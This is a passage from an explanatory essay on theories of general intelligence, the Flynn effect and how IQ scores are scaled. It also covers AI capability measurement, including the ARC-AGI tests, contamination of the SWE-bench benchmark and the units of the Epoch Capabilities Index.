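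Now suppose the two limits are uncorrelated across the population and have equal variance. Each final level is proportional to its own limit plus 0.3 times the other. Ignoring the common divisor, the covariance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and each variance is 1 + 0.3² = 1.09. The correlation between the final levels is therefore 0.6 / 1.09, or about 0.55, even though the limits are uncorrelated.

With more abilities, much weaker help between them is enough to produce a general factor. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities that had independent limits and helped one another with weights of only 0.05. The final levels correlated at about 0.5, and a model with one general factor fitted them well. The results looked almost the same in another simulation, where the abilities did not help one another but their limits correlated at 0.5, as they would if they had a common cause.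 When the researchers made the weights 0.08 within four groups of abilities and 0.02 between them, the scores produced four group factors with a general factor above them.

In this model, people can have a high g for different reasons. One may have an exceptionally high limit for memory, another for language, and a third may have no low limits. A researcher who looked for a biological property shared by all three would not find one.

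The model also explains why tests in infancy predict adult intelligence so poorly. A 1949 study found essentially no correlation between scores in the first three years of life and scores at 18, though scores from later in childhood correlated highly with scores at 18. In the model, early scores depend on starting levels and growth rates, which do not affect the final result. The model's weights must be kept small, because if they are too large, every ability grows forever.

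A good fit to adult scores cannot show that mutualism is true, since a common cause would fit them too. Researchers can learn more by testing the same people twice. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and visual puzzles, retested 566 of them about a year and a half later, and compared three explanations for the changes.

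If a growing general ability, g, caused the gains on both tests, neither skill would affect the other. If people used their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, as Raymond Cattell had proposed, good reasoners would gain more vocabulary, but a large vocabulary would not improve reasoning. Mutualism predicts effects in both directions, and the researchers found both. People who began with larger vocabularies improved more at the puzzles (standardised effect 0.20), and people who began with better puzzle scores gained more vocabulary (0.14).

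The mutualism model fitted far better than the other two, but the study's g came from only two tests, so it is a poor stand-in for a g computed from a broad battery. Mutualism's advantage also shrank when the researchers let age affect both the test scores and g in the rival model. The difference in the Bayesian information criterion fell from 29 points to 7, though it still favoured mutualism. The two effects are also small, each accounting for about 2 to 4% of the differences in how much people improved.

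The study also does not show that learning words directly improves reasoning. Kievit and colleagues suggest that teachers may notice a pupil's large vocabulary and put the pupil in more demanding classes, which then improve other skills. This would still be a form of mutual help between skills, but an indirect one that depends on how the school places pupils.

In 2014, Gilles Gignac tested a different prediction, that the general factor should grow stronger during childhood if abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as they strengthen one another. Kievit and colleagues cite his work as evidence for g theory because it suggested that the structure of g was relatively stable between the ages of two and a half and ten. That is a problem for the strongest version of mutualism, in which all the correlations come from development. It is less of a problem for a mixed version, in which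 children already differ in some general way and the differences widen as abilities strengthen one another. Kievit and colleagues think such a mixture is the most likely.

Kovacs and Conway doubt that learning in one area helps much in distant ones. Practice at mental rotation may help with other spatial tasks, for example, but it is less clear why it would help with vocabulary. They find mutualism a more convincing explanation of group factors than of the correlations between those factors.

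### A bottleneck in attention

Kovacs and Conway's own explanation is process overlap theory. Like Thomson, they think tests correlate because they use some of the same processes. But they distinguish specific processes, which deal with one sort of material, such as words or shapes, from executive processes, which control attention whatever the material is. People use executive processes to keep a goal in mind, block out distractions and suppress a tempting wrong answer. Many different tests need executive processes, though no single process is common to all of them.

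One of their examples is the number series 2, 4, 8, with 9, 12, 14 and 20 as the possible next numbers. Most people immediately think of 16, which is not on the list. They have to suppress that answer and look for another rule, such as adding 2, then 4, then 6, which gives 14. The arithmetic is easy, but the question requires self-control. A puzzle made of shapes can require the same self-control, which is why the theory predicts that scores on the two will correlate.

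Thomson's processes simply add up, so a strength in one makes up for a weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway allow this within an area but not between areas. Their item response model, in a slightly simplified notation, gives the chance of a correct answer as a product:

P(correct) = P₁ × P₂ × …, where Pₗ = 1 / (1 + e^(−Sₗ)) and Sₗ = Σₘ aₗ(θₗₘ − bₗ)

Each P is the chance of meeting the question's demands in one area, such as executive control or spatial skill. Within area *l*, θₗₘ is the person's level on process *m*, bₗ is the difficulty of the demands, and aₗ sets how sharply the chance of success depends on the gap between level and difficulty. Because S is a sum, a strong spatial process can make up for a weak one. But the P's are multiplied, so a person has to succeed in every area, and spatial skill cannot make up for losing track of the task.

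The table shows the chance of solving a spatial puzzle for four imaginary people. The percentages in the headings are their chances of meeting the executive and the spatial demands.

| | Spatial 50% | Spatial 90% | Gain from better spatial skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive 40% | 20% | 36% | 16 points |
| Executive 95% | 47.5% | 85.5% | 38 points |

The same improvement in spatial skill raises performance on spatial questions more than twice as much for people with strong executive control as for people with weak control. Weak control often makes people fail these questions before their spatial skill can make a difference, and it makes them fail verbal questions too. Different tests should therefore correlate more strongly among people of lower ability. Spearman noticed this pattern and called it the law of diminishing returns, and many later studies have also found it.

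In a commentary printed with the theory, Detterman and colleagues produced the same pattern in a simulation. They gave 2,500 imaginary people random, unrelated values for nine mental elements and scored each of nine tests by the weakest element it used. A few central elements were each used in several tests. The tests correlated at 0.51 among people with below-average scores and at 0.27 among the rest.

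Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from experiments on goal neglect, in which people understand a task but fail to keep its goal active. Participants watched two streams of letters and digits and read out the letters from one of them. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign indicated which stream to watch from then on. Some people ignored the sign, although they could repeat the instruction correctly before and after the task. Almost everyone with a fluid IQ score below 85 did this, but very few people with scores above 100 did. When the experimenters pointed out errors after each trial, the participants who had ignored the sign performed normally.

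The theory does not say exactly what the executive processes are, how they relate to one another or how to measure them. Conway and colleagues acknowledge this large gap and say they left it on purpose because researchers on attention disagree so much. One group treats the control of attention as a single broad ability, and another divides it into three functions.

This gap matters because the first of those views comes close to proposing a common cause. Burgoyne et al. (2022) argue that attention control can explain many of the correlations between broad abilities, and that it has the highest loading on g when researchers model these abilities together. If attention control turned out to be a single ability that nearly every test requires, it would be close to what Spearman was looking for. Process overlap theory is a distinct explanation only if there are several executive processes and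 they are at least partly independent.

Attention may also explain too little. One meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.48 between working memory and g, which would account for only about a quarter of the differences in g. In another commentary, Phillip Ackerman praised the theory as an account of working memory and abstract reasoning but found it very unsatisfactory as an account of general intelligence, because it leaves out most of the wider research on the subject.

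In *Simulating the Process Overlap Theory of Intelligence*, Han Hao tested whether the theory could produce the familiar statistical results. Hao generated test scores from samples of simulated mental processes, none of which was a general ability, and the standard higher-order model fit the scores well. Hao (2022), a dissertation supervised by Conway, also reports that a positive manifold emerged without any general ability.

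The higher-order model can fit data from a simulation with no general ability, so a good fit is not evidence that general ability exists. A simulation cannot show that human minds work the same way, since the programmer decides which processes exist. Researchers also need to fit rival models without g, as Kan and colleagues did, because if they fit only models with g, they cannot find out whether they need it.

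### A cause or an index

The dispute over mechanisms raises a more basic question about what kind of thing g is. In a reflective model, the latent variable causes the scores, as the temperature of a room causes the readings on several thermometers. The readings agree because they have the same cause. In a formative model, the measurements make up the variable, as the prices of bread, rent, fuel and many other things make up a consumer price index. The index goes up because rents go up, not the other way around.

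Most statistical models of intelligence are reflective, meaning that they treat g as a cause of the narrower abilities and those abilities as causes of test scores. Kovacs and Conway accept the second part. They think that spatial ability, for example, is real and causes people's scores on spatial tests. But they treat g as formative, meaning that it is a summary of the abilities, much as general health and socioeconomic status are summaries of their components. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of several specific abilities and does not measure a general one.

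An index can still be useful. Economists use price indices to compare years, and doctors can predict a good deal from a rating of general health. So we can't tell which kind of variable g is from the fact that it predicts school grades or job performance.

Borsboom and colleagues hold that a reflective model requires something real whose differences produce the differences in scores. Kovacs and Conway adopt this standard and add that a theory of g has to say what that thing is. It could be a process, a group of processes or some property that many processes share. Researchers have proposed mental energy, speed and white matter, but none of these proposals has succeeded so far.

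Interventions that raise test scores could help distinguish these explanations, because each predicts a different pattern of gains. If g is a common cause, raising it should raise scores on all tests, with the largest gains on those with the highest loadings. If g is an index, training one component would raise the total but not the scores on unrelated tests. Mutualism predicts that the gain would begin in one ability and slowly spread to others. The rise in test scores over the twentieth century, discussed in the next section, provides a rough natural experiment.

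Gottfredson objects that Kovacs and Conway are attacking a claim no g theorist has made, that g is a single process or has one place in the brain. Eysenck described IQ as a measure of the brain's total effectiveness, which depends on billions of cells interacting. In Gottfredson's view, g can emerge from many processes and still act as a single capacity when a person learns, works or takes a test. She regards process overlap theory as a useful addition to g theory because it describes how the brain might produce g.

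She also finds it inconsistent that Kovacs and Conway accept fluid ability as real but reject g, even though the two correlate almost perfectly. They answer that two things can be statistically indistinguishable in a healthy population and still be different. Damage to the frontal lobes impairs fluid reasoning, for example, while tests of acquired knowledge, which also contribute to g, often show no loss.

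Gottfredson's reply narrows the disagreement, partly by giving up the simplest idea of general ability. If g is the total effectiveness of many separate processes, the remaining dispute is whether that total itself affects test scores. In Thomson's model it does not, because a score depends only on the processes the test uses. Two people with the same total can therefore score differently if they are good at different processes. Gottfredson thinks the brain is more unified and responds as a whole. Correlations between test scores cannot show which view is right, which is also a reason for caution about the general factors that researchers now compute for AI models.

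The answer affects whether it makes sense to ask if scores track "real intelligence" linearly. If g reflects a common cause such as neural efficiency, there is a quantity in the brain that scores could stretch or compress, and someone might one day measure it independently and plot scores against it. If g is an index, there is no underlying quantity for scores to distort. Its scale depends on which abilities people include and how they weight them, just as the rate of inflation depends on what goes into the shopping basket. One could still ask whether scores track each component ability linearly. In process overlap theory they do not, because success on a question depends on several abilities multiplied together.

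## Test scores that rise without a matching rise in general ability

During the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points per decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. If the rise came from a stronger common cause, the tests with the highest g loadings should have gained the most.

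### A century of gains

Published averages hide the rise in scores because test makers reset the mean to 100 whenever they revise a test. Researchers can detect the rise by giving the same people an old version and a new one, or by giving one version to people born in different decades. In the first case, people score lower on the new version. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports a worldwide gain between 1909 and 2013 of about 30 points overall, 35 in fluid ability and 25 in crystallised ability.

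By the standards of 2013, the average person of 1909 would have had an IQ of about 70, near the usual cutoff for an intellectual disability. It is hard to believe that half the adults of 1909 were intellectually disabled, so the rise in scores probably exaggerates any change in general ability. People also gained most on puzzles made of unfamiliar shapes and patterns, which is strange because psychologists had designed those puzzles to depend as little as possible on schooling.

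The rise has since slowed or stopped in some countries and reversed in others. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries and an analysis that found them in 13 countries across Africa, Europe and the Americas. Reports conflict even within a country. In Austria, some studies found losses, while *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* describes gains between 2005 and 2018.

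### Checking whether g has risen

A test can compare two generations only if its scores relate to the underlying ability in the same way in both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. Suppose schools start teaching number series. A pupil in the later generation will then do better on a number series test than an earlier pupil with the same g. The average score goes up, but part of the increase comes from the lessons.

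Researchers check for this by fitting a factor model to both generations at once. They test for measurement invariance by first requiring each test to have the same loading in both generations, then the same intercept, which is the score the model expects from someone of average ability. If the second requirement makes the model fit much worse, a rise in the common factors cannot explain all the gains. *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant Over Time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) applied this method to five data sets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, and invariance failed in all five. Ability may still have risen, but researchers cannot infer how much from the scores. The recent decline in fluid ability among German students did pass a check for invariance, so it is easier to interpret as a real loss than the earlier gains are as a real improvement.

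A second method compares each test's score gain with its g loading. Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier combined the available studies in *Is the Flynn Effect on g?* (2013) and found a correlation of −0.38 between the two, meaning that scores tended to rise less on tests with higher loadings. This suggested to them that the Flynn effect was not a rise in g.

Correlating tests' gains with their g loadings can give the wrong answer. Suppose average g rises by half a standard deviation. Four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 should then rise by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 standard deviations, so gains and loadings correlate perfectly. Now suppose that children also start playing a game that trains the fourth skill, which adds another 0.60 to that test, for a total gain of 0.85. The correlation drops from 1 to −0.66, even though g has risen by the same amount. The method can also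 miss gains that are unrelated to g. If every test in the first example gained another full standard deviation for reasons unrelated to g, the correlation would still be 1.

Large gains on fluid tests are also ambiguous. They appear closely related to g when judged by the fluid group factor, but much less so when judged by individual tests, because vocabulary tests often have higher g loadings than fluid tests.

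Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) used a more direct method in *To g or Not to g?*. They analysed the scores of 1,187 children from the Louisville Twin Study, who took one or more of three successive versions of the Wechsler children's test between 1957 and 1999. Overall IQ rose by 3.05 points per decade of birth. They then fitted a model in which a rising general factor produced all the gains, and tested whether each of the 11 subtests had risen by more or less than its loading on that factor predicted.

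Eight of the 11 tests departed from the prediction. Coding, in which children quickly copy symbols according to a key, rose by about 3 IQ points per decade more than expected. Vocabulary rose by about 3 points less than expected and showed no significant gain when the researchers analysed it alone. Scores on visual puzzles generally rose more than the model predicted, and scores on verbal tests rose less. The departures were modest, though. A single factor also fitted the scores poorly to begin with, so the study tests a rather crude version of g.

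Some psychologists call such gains "hollow", meaning that people have improved at particular tests without becoming more intelligent. Giangrande and colleagues reject this because they regard g as a statistical index that should not be equated with intelligence, and because other theories, such as mutualism, allow uneven gains. They also compare the gains with the harm from iodine deficiency or a brain injury, which nobody dismisses just because it affects some subtests more than their g loadings would predict.

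The second argument is persuasive about the practical value of the gains, but it includes the concession that a society can get much better at solving visual puzzles, and benefit from it, without a proportional rise in general ability. The Austrian results fit this description. Scores there rose while the correlations among the tests weakened, which might happen if people specialise more. "Decreasing g" in that study's title refers to these weaker correlations. As Giangrande and colleagues explain, they do not show whether the average level of g has risen or fallen.

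### Schooling and practice

Better schooling is a common explanation for the Flynn effect. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (2015), Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined what schooling improves. They used records of 1,091 people born in 1936 who took an intelligence test in Scotland at age 11 and ten varied tests at about 70. Those who had stayed in education longer did better at 70 than their childhood scores predicted.

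The researchers compared three explanations. Education might raise g, which then raises all ten scores; it might raise g and also improve some skills directly; or it might improve only particular skills. The third model fitted best. Education was not assigned at random, and one test at 11 cannot capture every difference between those who left school early and those who stayed on. Even so, the advantage was still there half a century later, which suggests that a gain can be lasting and useful without a rise in g.

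Practice on the tests themselves gives a clearer case, since nobody expects a person to become more intelligent by taking the same test twice. *Retesting in Selection* (Hausknecht et al., 2007) combined 50 studies and found that people scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher the second time, or roughly four IQ points. *Score Gains on g-Loaded Tests* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) found a correlation of −1.00 between gains and g loadings after correcting for measurement error. Its method has the weaknesses described above, so that figure is too neat to take literally, but it makes sense that more g-loaded tests would improve less. Someone who has worked out how to solve a puzzle can use the same method again, while seeing a list of unfamiliar words once does little for a person's vocabulary.

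### Skill that training data can buy

Intelligence tests work as well as they do partly because the people who take them have had broadly similar experience. Most adults in a country have met many of the same words, so the size of a person's vocabulary is some evidence of how readily that person learns words. The comparison is less reliable between generations, and it fails between a person and a computer program that has processed much of the internet.

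In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued that developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a given task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. A program that stored the right move for every chess position would play chess perfectly but could not play draughts. Chollet therefore separated skill from intelligence, which he defined as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

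The formal version has three ingredients besides the range of tasks. *Priors* are what the system knows before it starts. *Experience* is the information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the final test departs from that experience. Very roughly, a system earns credit on each task in proportion to

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over the tasks. If two students reach the same standard in Spanish, one after 100 hours of lessons and the other after 1,000, the first has shown more intelligence in this sense, provided neither already knew Italian. Chollet measured all three ingredients by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe them. No general procedure can calculate that length, so the formula serves as a guide to designing tests and cannot itself produce a score.

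*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), an essay in dialogue form, objects that the ordinary notion of intelligence is too broad to reduce to efficient learning, though it accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence. The objection seems right about the ordinary use of the word, since an experienced doctor who reaches a difficult diagnosis is using intelligence even if she learns nothing new from the case. Chollet's definition is still useful because it focuses on how efficiently a test-taker learns, which a high score does not measure.

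### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's paper came with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. The rules need only ideas that children pick up by about the age of four, such as counting and that objects persist. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers should not help. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

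Machines did much worse on these puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, systems that trained further on each puzzle's own examples reached 53.5%. Models that reason at length before answering then closed most of the gap. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports a score of 96.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

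The foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. People need about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the older ones. The foundation describes all the puzzles as solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the two to ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. A typical person would not solve them all, which is why The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) could describe a score of 75% as well above human level.

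Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly, and costs varied widely. The winner of the 2025 competition solved 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% at $0.81, and 54% at $31 when the start-up Poetiq added software that made it check and revise its answers. By December 2025, Poetiq had reached 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for under $8 per puzzle, though on the public puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the competition a year later with 91.25% on the private set, using a system that ran without internet access.

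Cost per puzzle measures a different kind of efficiency from the one Chollet defined, because it leaves out what the model absorbed in training. CompressARC, a program that Chollet and colleagues describe, starts from random settings rather than prior training. It learns from one puzzle at a time and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single graphics card. It scores far below Gemini, but its experience is only a handful of grids. Its designers did build in some knowledge of grids, which counts among its priors.

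ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people, so a program that tries everything does badly. To set the human standard, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. It paid them about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

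In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave the two models 0.43% and 0.18%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists its results at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
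| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns describe the same model. In the standard set-up, it could keep only the notes it chose to write down. With the provider's features, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. At low effort, this change alone raised the score by 80 points. OpenAI had already found something similar with an earlier model (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

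The lower scores are arguably unfair to the model, as a memory test would be to someone who had to leave the room after every question. But the foundation thinks a truly general system should cope with the standard set-up. Both positions are reasonable, and in either case the score can jump without any change in the model.

The higher scores are impressive by the test's own standards. With the memory features, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and it used about half as many moves on average. The foundation had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and acknowledges that it did not. Faisal reports that by December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with memory features and 70.3% without them, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

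ARC Prize does not treat these results as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals that are far simpler than those of the real world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader doubt that the series may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. Counting moves also leaves part of Chollet's problem unsolved, because it measures how much experience a player needs inside the game but not how much relevant experience the player already had.

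### Contamination and training to the test

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The score then partly measures memory. This is like practicing for an IQ test, except that the model may have been trained on the answers as well as the questions.

OpenAI documented a case of this in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The benchmark consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model receives a description of a bug and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model cannot see. The original fixes are public because the projects are.

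OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not require. The model's written reasoning included the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task from little more than its identification number.

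The audit also found many bad questions. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed, usually because the tests rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who had not seen the original repairs might score no higher than about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. Near that ceiling, a model that has memorized the original repairs has an advantage over one that is only good at programming. The scores had therefore become unreliable, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorization had added.

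OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. With that many broken tasks, a model could not have scored 80.3% without passing some of them. A few had tests weak enough for incomplete repairs to pass, and in others a model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

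ARC-AGI kept its official test puzzles private to prevent this, but Chollet and colleagues believe that training on similar puzzles has got around the protection. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the invented puzzles could cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that few private ones would be really new. As evidence, they cite a test in which Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's colour numbering, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although nobody had told it the numbering or mentioned ARC. This shows that the model had seen ARC material. They say they cannot tell whether anyone trained it on such material deliberately or how much the exposure helped.

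### Whether broad training makes general skill

A defender of current methods can reply that training on millions of varied problems may be how general skill develops. Children spend years on exercises, and people don't usually say that a pupil who has practised many kinds of algebra only appears to understand it. If a model's training covers so much that hardly any task is unfamiliar, it may matter little whether we call the result intelligence or a very large stock of skills.

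Results on ARC-AGI-3 support the reply, because its designers tried to make every game unlike existing games and unlike the others in the set. Astra invented a compact notation for tracking each game's objects and rules. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that wrote down which rules they had confirmed and which guesses they had ruled out. They scored 75.56% without any training on the test games. Stored answers cannot explain such results. Chollet and colleagues themselves accept that reasoning models can adapt to tasks some distance from their training, and call this genuine progress.

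They add that the models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and where their answers could be checked automatically during training. Human reasoning also depends partly on knowledge, although they argue that it does not. In the psychologist Peter Wason's card experiment, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most succeed when it is about who may drink alcohol, although the logic is the same.

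Familiarity helps people as well as machines, so the disagreement is about how far a skill extends beyond what the learner has practised. If a coding score rises because a model has memorised old repairs, the gain will not carry over to a new program at all. Skill at working out the rules of unfamiliar games may carry over to many other tasks, but game scores cannot measure how much. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas, so a large stock of practised methods should help less.

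## How ranks and pass rates become units of ability

Measuring how much more able one test-taker is than another requires converting right and wrong answers into units of ability. IQ tests and the best-known index of AI capability both use units whose size was set partly by assumption.

### From raw scores to IQ points

Imagine that 1,000 adults take a 40-question reasoning test as its reference sample. The test makers match each score's rank to a position on the bell curve. That position, in standard deviations from the average, is the normal score *z*, which they convert to an IQ:

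IQ = 100 + 15 × *z*

| Correct answers | People who scored lower | Normal score | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 28 | 841 | 1 | 115 |
| 33 | 977 | 2 | 130 |
| 35 | 999 | 3 | 145 |

On this imaginary test, going from 100 to 115 takes eight more correct answers and moves a person past 341 people. Going from 130 to 145 takes two more correct answers and moves a person past 22 people. Both steps count as 15 points because they cover the same distance on the bell curve, which the test makers chose.

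Another curve would have fit the sample just as well. Suppose the test makers had thought ability was distributed more like income, with a few people far ahead of everyone else, and had given the four scores in the table 1, 2, 4 and 8 units. Nobody's rank would change, but the last step would be four times the size of the first. The test results cannot show which scale is right. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) calls the equality of such steps "literally true by stipulation".

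Stevens had accepted that averages of such scores can still be useful, and Lewis also explains why. Most statistical methods tolerate some stretching of the scale. The stretching matters when people ask how much higher one group scores than another, but often they conclude only that it scores higher.

### Whether ability comes in amounts

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell makes the more basic objection that psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, assumes abilities are quantities without testing whether they are. Edward Thorndike, a pioneer of educational testing, held that whatever exists at all exists in some amount. Michell considers this an empirical claim that could be false. A colonel outranks a captain and a captain outranks a sergeant, but it makes no sense to ask whether the first gap is twice the second. If abilities were like military ranks, fitting them to a bell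 curve would still turn them into evenly spaced numbers.

People can easily show that length is a quantity by laying two rods end to end and comparing them with a third. They can't combine two people's intelligence and compare it with a third person's in the same way. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey worked out conjoint measurement, which tests for quantity without combining objects. It uses only the order of outcomes that two factors, such as a person's ability and a question's easiness, jointly affect.

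Suppose three groups of pupils answer three questions with these success rates:

| | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low group | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Middle group | 25% | 45% | 70% |
| High group | 55% | 65% | 90% |

The low group does better on the medium question (30%) than the middle group does on the hard one (25%), so going from hard to medium helps more than going from the low group to the middle group. The middle group does better on the easy question (70%) than the high group does on the medium one (65%), so going from medium to easy helps more than going from the middle group to the high group. If ability and easiness come in amounts that add up, going from hard to easy should help more than going from the low group to the high group. But the low group gets 50% on the easy question and the high group gets 55% on the hard one, so no set of amounts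 could produce these results. If the high group had got 40% on the hard question, the table would have passed.

A table this small is a weak test. Nine different success rates can be ordered in 42 ways that always give more able groups and easier questions the higher rates, and 36 of those orderings pass. Larger tables are stricter tests, but success rates are only estimates, so a failure may be due to chance.

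Defenders of mental measurement often rely on a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It uses the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log(odds) = ability − difficulty

Suppose one pupil has an 88% chance of answering a question correctly and another has a 73% chance. The first pupil's odds are about 2.7 times the second's, which in this model is a difference of one unit of ability. On a question two units harder, their chances fall to 50% and 27%, but the ratio of their odds is still 2.7. The comparison between the pupils does not depend on the question, a property Rasch called specific objectivity. *The Five 'S's to Rasch Measurement* presents it as his version of fundamental measurement. Because ability and difficulty add up in the formula, success rates that follow it exactly always pass the test for quantity.

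Real questions often do not fit Rasch's model. Some separate strong and weak test-takers sharply and others hardly at all, so most item response models give each question a slope as well as a difficulty. *Construct Problems with Descriptive IRT*, which argues for Rasch's approach, treats differing slopes as a fault in the questions. Suppose weak spellers get one word right 38% of the time and a second word 5% of the time, while strong spellers get the first right 73% of the time and the second 95%. The first word is easier than the second for weak spellers but harder for strong ones, so the words have no fixed order of difficulty. The paper proposes writing, selecting and checking questions until they fit the model.

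This makes the evidence partly circular. As Lewis notes, data will fit a model if testers have selected the data to fit it. Michell has also pointed out that if every question were perfect, so that everyone above a certain ability got it right and everyone below got it wrong, the answers would put people in order but would not show the distances between them. It is suspicious if equal intervals disappear as measurement improves. Lewis offers the possible reply that questions whose success rates rise gradually with ability carry more information than questions with a sharp cut-off, so the perfect questions may not be better measurements.

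Even if Rasch's model fit the data perfectly, we would still have to choose a scale. *The Five 'S's* gives the model in two forms, one that subtracts difficulty from ability and one that divides ability by difficulty. People at 0, 1 and 2 on the first scale are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4 on the second. Both forms predict the same answers, but the gaps between these people are equal only on the first scale. Measures of AI progress involve the same choice.

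### How the Epoch Capabilities Index gets its units

Most AI benchmarks distinguish between models for only a few years. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to put all the models and all the benchmarks on one scale. The research group Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula is an item response model that treats each benchmark as one question:

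score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The link function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) is 0.88. A model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, because σ(−1) is 0.27. So the two models are about 3 units apart. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

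The slope depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep and a small improvement in ability causes a large jump in score, as in Vaintrob's objection. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, such a benchmark cannot distinguish between models far above or far below the difficulty of its questions, while one with questions that range from easy to hard covers more models but separates them less precisely.

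We can compare models that have never taken the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the easier one, model A scores 27% and model B scores 88%, so B is 3 units above A. On the harder one, B scores 27% and model C scores 88%, so C is 3 units above B and 6 units above A. Ho and colleagues' program fits all the models and benchmarks at once, by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings.

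The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. In November 2026, Epoch reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a record score of 174, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2.

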